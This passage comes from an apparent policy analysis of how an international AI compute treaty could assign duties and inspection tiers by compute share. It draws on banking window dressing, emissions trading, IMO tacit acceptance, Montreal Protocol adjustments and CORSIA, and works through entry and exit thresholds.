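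*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) points out that a planner usually knows less than a firm about what the firm can produce. A manager who could double output can therefore present a small increase as the best possible. Similarly, a government knows far more than a treaty agency about its own data centres. It can respond to the ratchet by buying fewer chips or by hiding some of the ones it has. If the treaty is meant to slow AI development, its supporters might welcome fewer purchases. Hiding chips is much worse, because the chips still exist but inspectors do not know where they are.

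Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran an experiment in which firms could respond to higher output by demanding more or cutting pay. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it. The experiment was about labour markets, where a worker can leave a firm that raises its demands. A state cannot take its chips to a competing treaty agency, so the result does not show that rivalry between the United States and China would stop either from holding back. Rivalry may well keep both countries buying anyway, because each values the chips more when the other has them.

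### Fixed and updated base years in emissions trading

Economists have studied a closely related problem in emissions trading. Under grandfathering, a government gives companies free emission permits according to their past emissions. If the base year is fixed and already over, a company can't change its allocation. If the government keeps updating the base year, a company that emits more today gets more free permits later. A duty based on recalculated compute shares creates the opposite incentive, because a higher past figure brings a burden instead of a benefit.

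Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, analysed this in a model with two periods. Companies know in the first period how their decisions will affect their permits in the second. The result depends on what determines the permit price:

- In a small, open trading system, outside markets set the price. The best allocation for the second period then ignores everything that individual companies did in the first.
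- In a closed system, the companies' own demand sets the price. Updating does no harm if permits are proportional to first-period emissions, with or without an added amount that companies cannot influence. The allocation must not depend on past output.

The difference comes from the permit price. If each tonne emitted today earns future permits worth €2, companies in a closed system will pay up to €2 more for a permit today, so the price rises by €2 and cancels the reward. Total emissions cannot rise because the number of permits is fixed. In an open system, the price does not adjust, so companies emit too much.

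Chips could meet a similar condition if manufacturers sold everything they could make and every buyer's state owed the same amount per chip. The duty would then lower the price buyers were willing to pay, and the same chips would go to the same countries. The condition would fail if some states stayed outside the treaty, since they would owe nothing. A duty based on shares would fail it even if every state joined, because an extra chip would raise some states' duty more than others'.

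### What one more chip would cost

A two-period model shows how large the difference is. In the first period, a state chooses its compute, x, while the rest of the world has R. The world total is C = x + R, and the state's share is s = x ÷ C. In the second period, the state pays s × B, its part of the treaty's budget B, based on the first-period count. One more unit of compute raises its share by:

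ds/dx = R ÷ (x + R)² = (1 − s) ÷ C

Let v be what that unit would earn beyond its own cost, and δ the value today of a dollar paid in the next period. The state buys the unit if:

v > δ × B × (1 − s) ÷ C

Under a fixed list, the right-hand side is zero once the parties have settled the names and the payments. The term 1 − s appears because a state's own purchases also raise the world total, which dilutes its share. For a small state this dilution is negligible, but for a very large one it is most of the effect. With a $100 million budget and 55 million H100-equivalents in the world, roughly the total expected at the end of 2026, the extra payments would be:

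| State's share of compute | Extra payment next year for one more H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | $1.82 |
| 10% | $1.64 |
| 70% | $0.55 |

The state with 70% of the world's compute therefore faces less than a third of the deterrent that a very small state faces. It also gains less by holding back, because it would have to give up a fifth of its chips to lower its share from 70% to 65%. A state with 1% could reduce its share by the same proportion by giving up about 7% of its chips. A flat charge per H100-equivalent would deter every state equally, but the agency would not know in advance how much money the charge would raise.

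Averaging does little to change this incentive. Suppose a very small state keeps a chip for one annual count, world compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the budget stays the same. The table shows when the state would pay for that chip:

| Method | First bill | Second bill | Third bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year's share | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of three yearly shares | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of three-year average compute | 64% | 26% | 10% |

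The total is the same in each case, but if the state discounts future payments by 5% a year, averaging the shares lowers the cost of the chip's duty by about 5%, and averaging compute lowers it by about 2%. The delay might be worth more to politicians than these percentages, because under averaged shares a government that expected to lose office after the first bill would leave two-thirds of the cost to its successor.

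### What banks do before the count

The rules for large international banks provide the best evidence on how organisations respond to tiers based on a share that is recalculated every year. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, gives each of about 80 banks a score every year. The score is a weighted average of the bank's market share in a dozen or so activities. A bank that scores at least 1.3% becomes a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital. Banks with higher scores go into higher tiers, each one percentage point wide. In the version that applied until 2021, year-end figures determined nearly 87% of the score.

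*Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) used quarterly data on 166 banks in the European Union to estimate their scores at times other than year-end. It found that the banks on the list shrank before the year-end count, lowering their scores by almost 0.2 percentage points on average and by more than 0.7 in some cases. Without these reductions, three more banks would have been on the list and ten would have been in a higher tier in at least one year. Together, these thirteen banks avoided more than €31 billion in additional capital requirements.

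Year-end reductions can have other causes, including taxes and customers' demand for cash. To isolate the rule's effect, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, comparing banks near a threshold with banks further away, before and after the rule took effect in 2016. The two groups behaved much alike before the rule, but afterwards those near a threshold cut their privately traded derivatives significantly more at year-end. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end fall in these contracts to the rule. That half had a face value of roughly €30 trillion, about 5% of the world total. Their later brief, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, gives a range of 3% to 5%. They found weaker evidence for short-term secured loans, which banks also reduce before reporting dates.

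A state could lower its reported compute by timing deliveries of hardware, although it cannot shed a data centre for a week as easily as a bank can shed derivatives. If its compute grows 2.5-fold a year, about a fifth of its stock at the end of December arrived in the previous three months. A state with 1.2% of the world's compute could report 0.96% by delaying those deliveries until 1 January. An agency could block this by averaging monthly counts. Naylor and colleagues cite evidence from a different banking rule that averaging helps. European banks assessed on quarter-end figures withdrew from lending markets at those dates much more than banks elsewhere that had to average daily figures. Monthly averages would create a smaller loophole, because a data centre that opened in December would count for only a twelfth of its size that year.

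Averages do not stop a state from staying at 0.99% all year. Garcia and colleagues recommend combining the formula with supervisors' judgement, and bank authorities can already list a bank that falls below the threshold in exceptional cases. A treaty body with the same power could add a state that was clearly managing its figures, but its decisions would be open to political pressure. A duty that rose smoothly with compute would remove the reason to stop at 0.99%, but it would slightly discourage states from adding any chip. Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a tier would not solve the problem, because a state could stay just below the entry threshold.

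Even a well-documented loophole can take years to close. The Basel Committee called window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018 and proposed changes to the scoring rules in March 2024. It published the final amendments on 16 October 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026).

### Siting, renting and hiding chips

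A state can also keep its access to compute while another state is responsible for the chips. Suppose a state has 500,000 of the world's 55 million H100-equivalents, a 0.9% share, and its largest cloud company wants another 100,000. Installing them at home would raise the state's share to 1.1%. If the company installs them in a neighbouring country, counting chips by location leaves the state's share at 0.9%.

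Counting by owner would bring the chips back into the state's total. But the company could then sell them to a firm in the host country and rent them back, or move its own headquarters. G42's possible change of nationality shows that a company may have other reasons to move its headquarters.

Counting chips by user would defeat the sale and rental if the agency could identify the customer behind any intermediary. But the same state could then lower its total by installing all 600,000 H100-equivalents at home and renting 100,000 to foreign customers, which would let it report a 0.9% share. Its government would still control the buildings and could take the chips back in a crisis.

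Under-reporting works under all three rules. A state with 10% of world compute that hid half its chips would report 5.3%, and its contribution to a $100 million budget would fall from $10 million to $5.3 million. The other parties would pay the difference, so they would have a reason to check its figures. They might also start hiding their own chips. Garcia and colleagues describe this pressure among banks, where each bank's year-end reduction raises the scores of the others.

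To deter a government that cares only about money, a fine must exceed the saving from hiding chips divided by the chance of detection. Epoch AI's researchers assumed that a quarter of chip smuggling is discovered. If inspectors found the same share of hidden chips, the fine would have to be more than four times the saving. Comparing declarations with manufacturers' sales would make detection more likely, but it would help less with a state that makes its own chips, because that state might control both sets of figures.

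A state might even overstate its compute to lower an ally's share of the world total. If the treaty capped payments, a state already at the cap could do this without paying more. Adding a fictitious 5.5 million H100-equivalents to the world total would cut an ally's share from 1.05% to 0.95% and move it out of the heavy tier. The agency would therefore have to check for invented chips as well as hidden ones.

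### How large a duty would have to be

Demand for AI chips may be so strong that no plausible treaty cost would change how many a state buys. The arithmetic supports this for budget contributions. The American case over smuggled Supermicro servers implies a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. A very small state would pay $1.82 for one more of them in the first year and about $3 over four years, since the payment per chip falls as world compute grows. The treaty's budget would have to be about $60 billion a year to add 10% to the chip's price, which is about 19 times what the UN billed its members for its 2024 regular budget. For a state with 70% of world compute, it would have to be about $200 billion a year.

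Even 10% might not be enough, since G42 kept building in 2026 despite the reported doubling in the cost of large data centres.

Inspections could cost more than budget contributions. The first phase of Stargate UAE would hold chips worth about $4.6 billion at the Supermicro price. If the chips lasted four years, each day of complete shutdown would waste about $3 million, six times the Emirates' estimated annual contribution at the end of 2026. The If Anyone Builds It draft sets a default maximum of twenty inspections a year. If each one shut the site down for a day, the total cost would be about 5.5% of the chips' price over their lifetime. Most inspections would probably not require a complete shutdown, so the real cost should be much lower.

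The cost of a threshold falls mainly on states close to it. Suppose that heavy duties cost $10 million a year and each H100-equivalent earns a yearly profit of $1,800. To stay in the light tier, a state would give up at most about 5,600 H100-equivalents, or 0.01% of the world total. It would still build a planned site of 100,000 and accept the duties. But if inspections could expose military secrets, or if heavy duties included limits on what the state may train, a government might give up a whole data centre to avoid them, or refuse to join the treaty.

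Duties too light to stop a data centre from being built could still affect where companies build, since a company choosing between two similar countries might pick the one with lighter duties. The banks' behaviour suggests that such duties could also distort the count, because delaying a delivery or signing a lease costs far less than giving up the chips.

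## Treaty designs that combine a list with recalculation

A government that ratifies a formula knows how an agency will calculate its duties, but not how large they will become. If the parties split a $100 million annual budget by compute share, a state whose share grows from 0.5% to 5% will owe $5 million a year instead of $500,000, and its parliament will never have voted on the larger figure. Crossing a threshold could matter even more, because it could subject the state to foreign inspections.

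Drafters can reduce this uncertainty by setting out the duties of both tiers in the text, so that a parliament approves the heavier duties even if its state starts in the lighter tier. They can also cap payments and include a notice period that gives a state time to withdraw before a new duty starts. But some numbers will have to change as chips improve, including thresholds and the factors that convert each chip into H100-equivalents. Shipping and ozone treaties let similar numbers change without new ratification.

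### Tacit acceptance in shipping law

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees the SOLAS convention on ship safety and the MARPOL convention on pollution. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, an amendment needed express acceptance from two-thirds of the parties, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance for technical rules, so an amendment to those rules now takes effect unless enough governments object by a deadline.

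| Procedure | Vote to adopt | Time until it takes effect | What blocks it after the vote | Does it bind a state that objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS technical rules | Two-thirds of governments voting | 30 months after notice by default, or at least 18 | Objections from over a third of governments, or from governments with half of world tonnage | No |
| MARPOL annexes | Two-thirds of parties voting | At least 16 months after adoption | Objections from a third of parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | No |
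| Montreal Protocol adjustments | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of parties voting, with majorities in two groups | Normally six months after notice | Nothing | Yes |

Governments have two years to object to a SOLAS amendment, or a different period of at least one year if two-thirds of the governments voting choose it, according to the text in the maritime law database i-law. The amendment takes effect six months after that period ends. Tacit acceptance does not apply to the convention's main articles, and amendments to those bind only governments that have accepted them, according to the SOLAS text in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*. Under Article X of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, a state that joins late accepts the convention as amended by then.

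Objection by tonnage protects the states whose ships would bear most of the cost of a change. Liberia has the largest fleet, with less than a fifth of the world's tonnage, so several states must object to block a change. Compute is much more concentrated, with 72% in the United States. If states with half the world's compute could block a change, the United States could do so alone, and the other states could not do so without it. Drafters could prevent the United States from blocking changes alone by requiring objections from at least four states that together hold half the compute.

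Letting objectors opt out would also cause problems in a compute treaty. A state about to enter the heavy tier would object and stay out of it. If one state rejected a new conversion factor for chips and the rest accepted it, the agency would have to calculate two sets of shares.

States can also dispute whether tacit acceptance should apply at all. In April 2025 an IMO committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limit. At the meeting called to adopt it that October, American and Saudi delegates proposed requiring explicit acceptance, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by a shipping association, explains that waiting for explicit acceptances could have delayed the framework past the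 fixed dates in its text, such as the January 2028 start of the first monitoring year, or prevented it from taking effect at all.

The governments never voted on the procedure, but voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. A year later they were no closer to adoption. Ship & Bunker predicted in *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) that adoption would slip into 2027, and reported that several delegations thought mandatory contributions fell outside the relevant MARPOL annex. Schuler (2026) wrote on 3 December in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* that governments were also reopening key provisions.

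Tacit acceptance has been the norm at the IMO for 50 years, but BIMCO notes that most MARPOL amendments are uncontentious. The Net-Zero Framework would have used the same procedure to create a fund that collected very large sums. The IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could do this, but the argument continued. An AI treaty would be safer if parliaments first ratified the duties to pay and to admit inspectors, and tacit acceptance covered only later changes to the numbers.

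### Adjustments that bind every party

The Montreal Protocol allows its parties to "adjust" some duties by a vote that also binds those that opposed the change. Under *Article 2* of the protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme, the secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the parties meet to consider it. If they can't reach consensus, adoption requires two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries operating under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary notifies all parties.

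Parties to the Montreal Protocol can use an adjustment to tighten the schedule for chemicals already controlled, or to change the weight given to each chemical's damage to the ozone layer. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which must be ratified, while adjustments take effect automatically, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A compute treaty could similarly let parties adjust the H100-equivalent value of a new chip or raise a threshold without ratification, but require ratification for a new kind of inspection.

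The 2007 adjustment on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), chemicals used in cooling and foam, shows how much a vote can change. Before it, developing countries only had to freeze production at 2015 levels until 2040. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* moved the freeze to 2013 and set it at the average of their 2009 and 2010 levels. *Montreal Adjustment*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists the required cuts that followed as 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020, 67.5% in 2025 and an average of 97.5% over a later ten-year period. The EPA put the resulting reduction in these countries' HCFC emissions at 58%.

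The parties agreed on this at their meeting of 17 to 21 September 2007, and it became binding on all of them on 14 May 2008 (IISD, 2008). Earlier adjustments also took about eight months to enter into force. The first set was dated 29 June 1990 and took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The parties voted for another set on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996).

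The parties have used this power at only seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the last in 2018, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The procedure would suit changing a threshold every few years better than deciding each year which states are in which tier. The treaty would need a formula for the annual decisions.

Under the original protocol's voting rule, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The amending text published by UNEP replaced this condition with a requirement for majorities in both groups. A compute treaty could similarly require majorities in both the heavy and the light tier. But if the heavy tier contained only the United States and China, each would have a veto, because a majority would require both votes. If the tier had a third member, any two could outvote the other.

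### The constitutional objection

US treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so a power to change a treaty's duties afterwards raises a constitutional question. The best-known case concerns the pesticide methyl bromide. A 1997 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and using it by 2005, except for critical uses. In March 2004 the protocol's parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, of which 7,659 could come from new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for allowing that full amount despite the parties' conditions on using existing stocks first.

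The group lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). Judge Randolph wrote for a federal appeals court that the parties' decisions were political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. If they were enforceable law, he reasoned, Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He compared the decisions to a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit agreed on later by the parties to a treaty on saving fuel, which nobody would think had changed American law.

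This is a serious objection to letting a treaty body set duties in the United States, but the ruling is narrower than it looks. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments. Congress had written into the Clean Air Act that the protocol includes adjustments adopted by its parties, so it had accepted those adjustments in advance. Congress took the opposite approach for methyl bromide, telling the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to go no further. The case note *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017) adds that the court's constitutional remarks were dicta, meaning they were not needed for the result and do not bind later courts.

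The court also stressed that the protocol left out the details of the exemption, so the parties' decisions filled gaps instead of applying a rule. A complete formula would leave fewer gaps. If the Senate approved a treaty in which heavy duties began at a 1% compute share, an agency that reported a country's share as 1.2% would be applying the Senate's rule. A later vote to lower the threshold to 0.5% would be harder to defend.

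Even if American courts cannot enforce a decision, it may still bind the United States under international law. A lawyer who served on the American delegation when the parties made the methyl bromide decisions argues this in Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). In an AI treaty, other governments could then complain that the United States had breached its obligations, but an inspector might still be unable to enter a data centre in Texas. The United States would need a domestic law giving inspectors access, which it could pass at ratification because any plausible rule would put it in the heavy tier from the start. States that might enter the tier years later are harder cases, but their parliaments could pass similar laws in advance, to apply only if their state crossed the threshold.

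Villalobos and Maas suggest a similar division of work for an AI framework convention. The convention would start with basic verification systems, and a conference of the parties could develop these without negotiating a new protocol.

### A working mixture in aviation

The Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) already combines a fixed list with annual recalculation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted it in 2016. Airlines must buy carbon credits to offset part of their emissions on flights between participating states.

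States took part in ICAO's scheme voluntarily from 2021 to 2026. From January 2027 it covers each state whose airlines had more than 0.5% of international air traffic in 2018, plus any others needed to reach 90% of the total when states are ranked from most traffic to least. Traffic is the weight carried multiplied by the distance flown. Least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer. ICAO will not update the 2018 shares each year, so a state whose airlines passed 0.5% in 2024 can stay out.

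The size of the duty does change every year. ICAO adds up emissions on the covered routes, E, and compares them with a baseline, B. The growth factor is:

g = (E − B) ÷ E

An airline's offsetting duty is its own emissions on covered routes multiplied by the factor g. Since 2024 the baseline has been 85% of 2019 emissions. The factor for 2024 was about 15%, so an airline that emitted 10 million tonnes on covered routes had to offset about 1.5 million, whether or not its own traffic had grown. From 2033, 15% of the duty will depend on the individual airline's growth.

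The recalculated half of the scheme required no offsets for its first three years, 2021 to 2023. The baseline was originally meant to be the average of 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic would have made that average very low. ICAO's Council therefore used 2019 alone, and the factor was zero in all three years. The Assembly then replaced this with the 85% baseline before airlines owed their first offsets, for 2024.

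The fixed list, which is based on 2018 traffic, has had no effect yet because it applies only from January 2027. The number of states that volunteered rose from 88 in 2021 to 129 in 2025. China and India did not volunteer, but their 2018 traffic puts both on the list, so 2027 will be the first real test of whether the list brings in states that stayed out.

CORSIA is a useful model because a government can know years ahead whether it will be covered, while the amount its airlines owe depends on current emissions. But air traffic shares change slowly enough for nine-year-old data to be tolerable. A compute treaty with this structure would need a list based on much newer data, or a way to add states as their compute shares grow.

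### Four ways to combine them

| Design | What happens when a state's compute changes | Main weakness | Duty it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with a review date | Parties reconsider the names every few years | They may fail to agree | Inspection in the first years |
| List with published criteria | Anyone can see that a name no longer fits, but parties still vote | A state can resist despite the figures | Detailed reporting |
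| Named core plus entry by share | Other states enter and leave by formula | Errors matter near the threshold | Inspection in the long run |
| Continuous proportional duty | The duty grows or shrinks with the share | Nobody knows the exact amount in advance | Funding |

A list with a review date can be used immediately, before the agency has any national reports. If the parties miss the date, the old list should stay in force until a new one replaces it, because letting it lapse would stop inspections in the states with the most chips. Keeping the old list is much less dangerous, but it gives unlisted states whose compute has grown no reason to agree to a new one. The design is therefore a reasonable way to start inspections, perhaps for three years, but a poor permanent arrangement.

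A treaty with published criteria names the states and gives the figures that a named state should meet. Negotiators can still use judgement, for instance about a state whose data centres mostly serve foreign users. An unlisted state that meets the criteria can still refuse to join the list. Such a refusal matters less for reporting than for inspections, because every state with a large site would have to file a basic annual report anyway, and the list would only decide who reports quarterly.

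A treaty could name the United States and China, the two largest holders of compute, as permanent core members and apply the formula only to other states. Both countries' legislatures would know that they were accepting inspections, and neither government could avoid them by adjusting its compute figures. Limits on dangerous training would still bind every state.

A proportional duty suits funding because payments are easy to divide and correct. A 20% error in a state's share makes its bill wrong by about 20%, and the agency can repay the difference the following year. A proportional duty also gives states no threshold to stay under, although the ratchet effect remains. If each state's bill were capped, parliaments would know the most their states could owe.

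### An entry and exit rule, worked through

Suppose a treaty names the United States and China to its heavy tier. Other states enter the tier when their average share over the last two years is at least 1%, and leave after three consecutive years below 0.7%. The table shows a growing state and a shrinking one, with the data error that delays the first state's entry and the one that delays the second's exit.

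| Year | Growing state's share | Two-year average | Average if data are 20% too low | Shrinking state's share | Share if data are 20% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60% | – | – | 1.20% | 1.44% |
| 2 | 0.90% | 0.75% | 0.60% | 0.90% | 1.08% |
| 3 | 1.30% | 1.10% | 0.88% | 0.65% | 0.78% |
| 4 | 1.50% | 1.40% | 1.12% | 0.60% | 0.72% |
| 5 | – | – | – | 0.55% | 0.66% |

With correct data, the growing state enters after year three and the shrinking state leaves after year five. If the growing state's figures are 20% too low, it enters a year late. If they are 20% too high, it still enters after year three, because its average after year two is only 0.90%.

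The shrinking state suffers more from an overestimate. If the figures are 20% too high, its estimated share first falls below 0.7% in year five. If its actual share then stays at 0.55%, it leaves after year seven, two years late. A 20% underestimate makes no difference, because its estimated share in year two would be 0.72%, still above 0.7%.

One wrong figure can delay a state's exit. If only the shrinking state's fourth-year figure were 20% too high, the count would restart and the state would again leave after year seven. A rule based on a three-year average below 0.7% would avoid this delay and give the same exit date with correct data. But under that rule, the state would leave after year four if it under-reported by 20% every year. Since states have a reason to under-report, requiring three separate years below the threshold is probably safer.

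The gap between 1% and 0.7% has to be wide enough to absorb such errors. With T and U again as the entry and exit thresholds, and e as the largest error in either direction, errors cannot push a state whose true share is constant both in and out if:

U ≤ T × (1 − e) ÷ (1 + e)

For an error of 20%, U should be at most 0.67%, so 0.7% is slightly too high, although it is low enough for errors of up to about 18%. The gap also means that a state with a true share of 0.85% could enter the tier because of two years of overestimates and remain there after the agency corrected its data.

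Averaging shares over two years can also bring a state into the heavy tier after its current share has fallen below the exit threshold, as would happen to the Emirates with Stargate UAE. On the schedule used earlier, they would have 0.46% of world compute at the end of 2026, 1.47% at the end of 2027 and, if they added nothing more, 0.59% at the end of 2028. Their two-year average would be 0.97% in 2027 and 1.03% in 2028, so they would not enter until after the 2028 count. If the agency instead divided the Emirates' total compute over the two years by the world's total, the result after the 2027 count would be 1.18%, and they would enter a year earlier. The growing state in the table would still enter after year three if world compute grew 2.5-fold a year.

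States would also need notice. If the agency counted chips on 31 December, collected reports by March and published shares in June, a six-month notice period would delay new duties until the following January. Inspections of the growing state would begin at the start of year five.

### When data are late or disputed

Suppose a state had a 0.9% share of compute last year and files no report this year. The agency estimates from chip sales and satellite images that the state's share is now between 0.9% and 1.5%. The treaty could keep the state in its old tier, let an independent panel decide, or apply a default estimate.

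Keeping a state in its old tier when it does not report is simple, and it works well for states already under heavy duties, which gain nothing by withholding figures. But for a growing state, not reporting becomes the easiest way to avoid inspections. A default estimate removes that advantage if the agency sets it high enough. The state's two-year average would be 0.9% with the lowest estimate, which would keep it out of the higher tier, and 1.2% with the highest, which would bring it in unless it supplied better figures. ICAO fills gaps in a similar way under CORSIA, using its own data for states that do not report their airlines' emissions.

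A panel is more useful when a state has reported on time but disagrees with the agency about, for example, who owns a data centre or how fast a new chip is. The panel needs a deadline and the power to decide. When the United States applied for methyl bromide exemptions in February 2003, two expert groups assessed the applications but could only make recommendations. The parties deadlocked that November and needed an extra meeting in March 2004. In a compute treaty, the panel's finding could take effect after 90 days unless two-thirds of the parties voted to overturn it.

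While the panel considers a dispute, some duties can apply immediately and others can wait. A state can pay its bill based on the agency's estimate and receive a refund if the panel later lowers its share. An inspection cannot be undone once foreigners have seen a sensitive site, so a state that disputes its entry into the tier could file quarterly reports immediately but admit inspectors only after the panel rules. A state that disputes whether it may leave the tier should keep admitting inspectors until the ruling.
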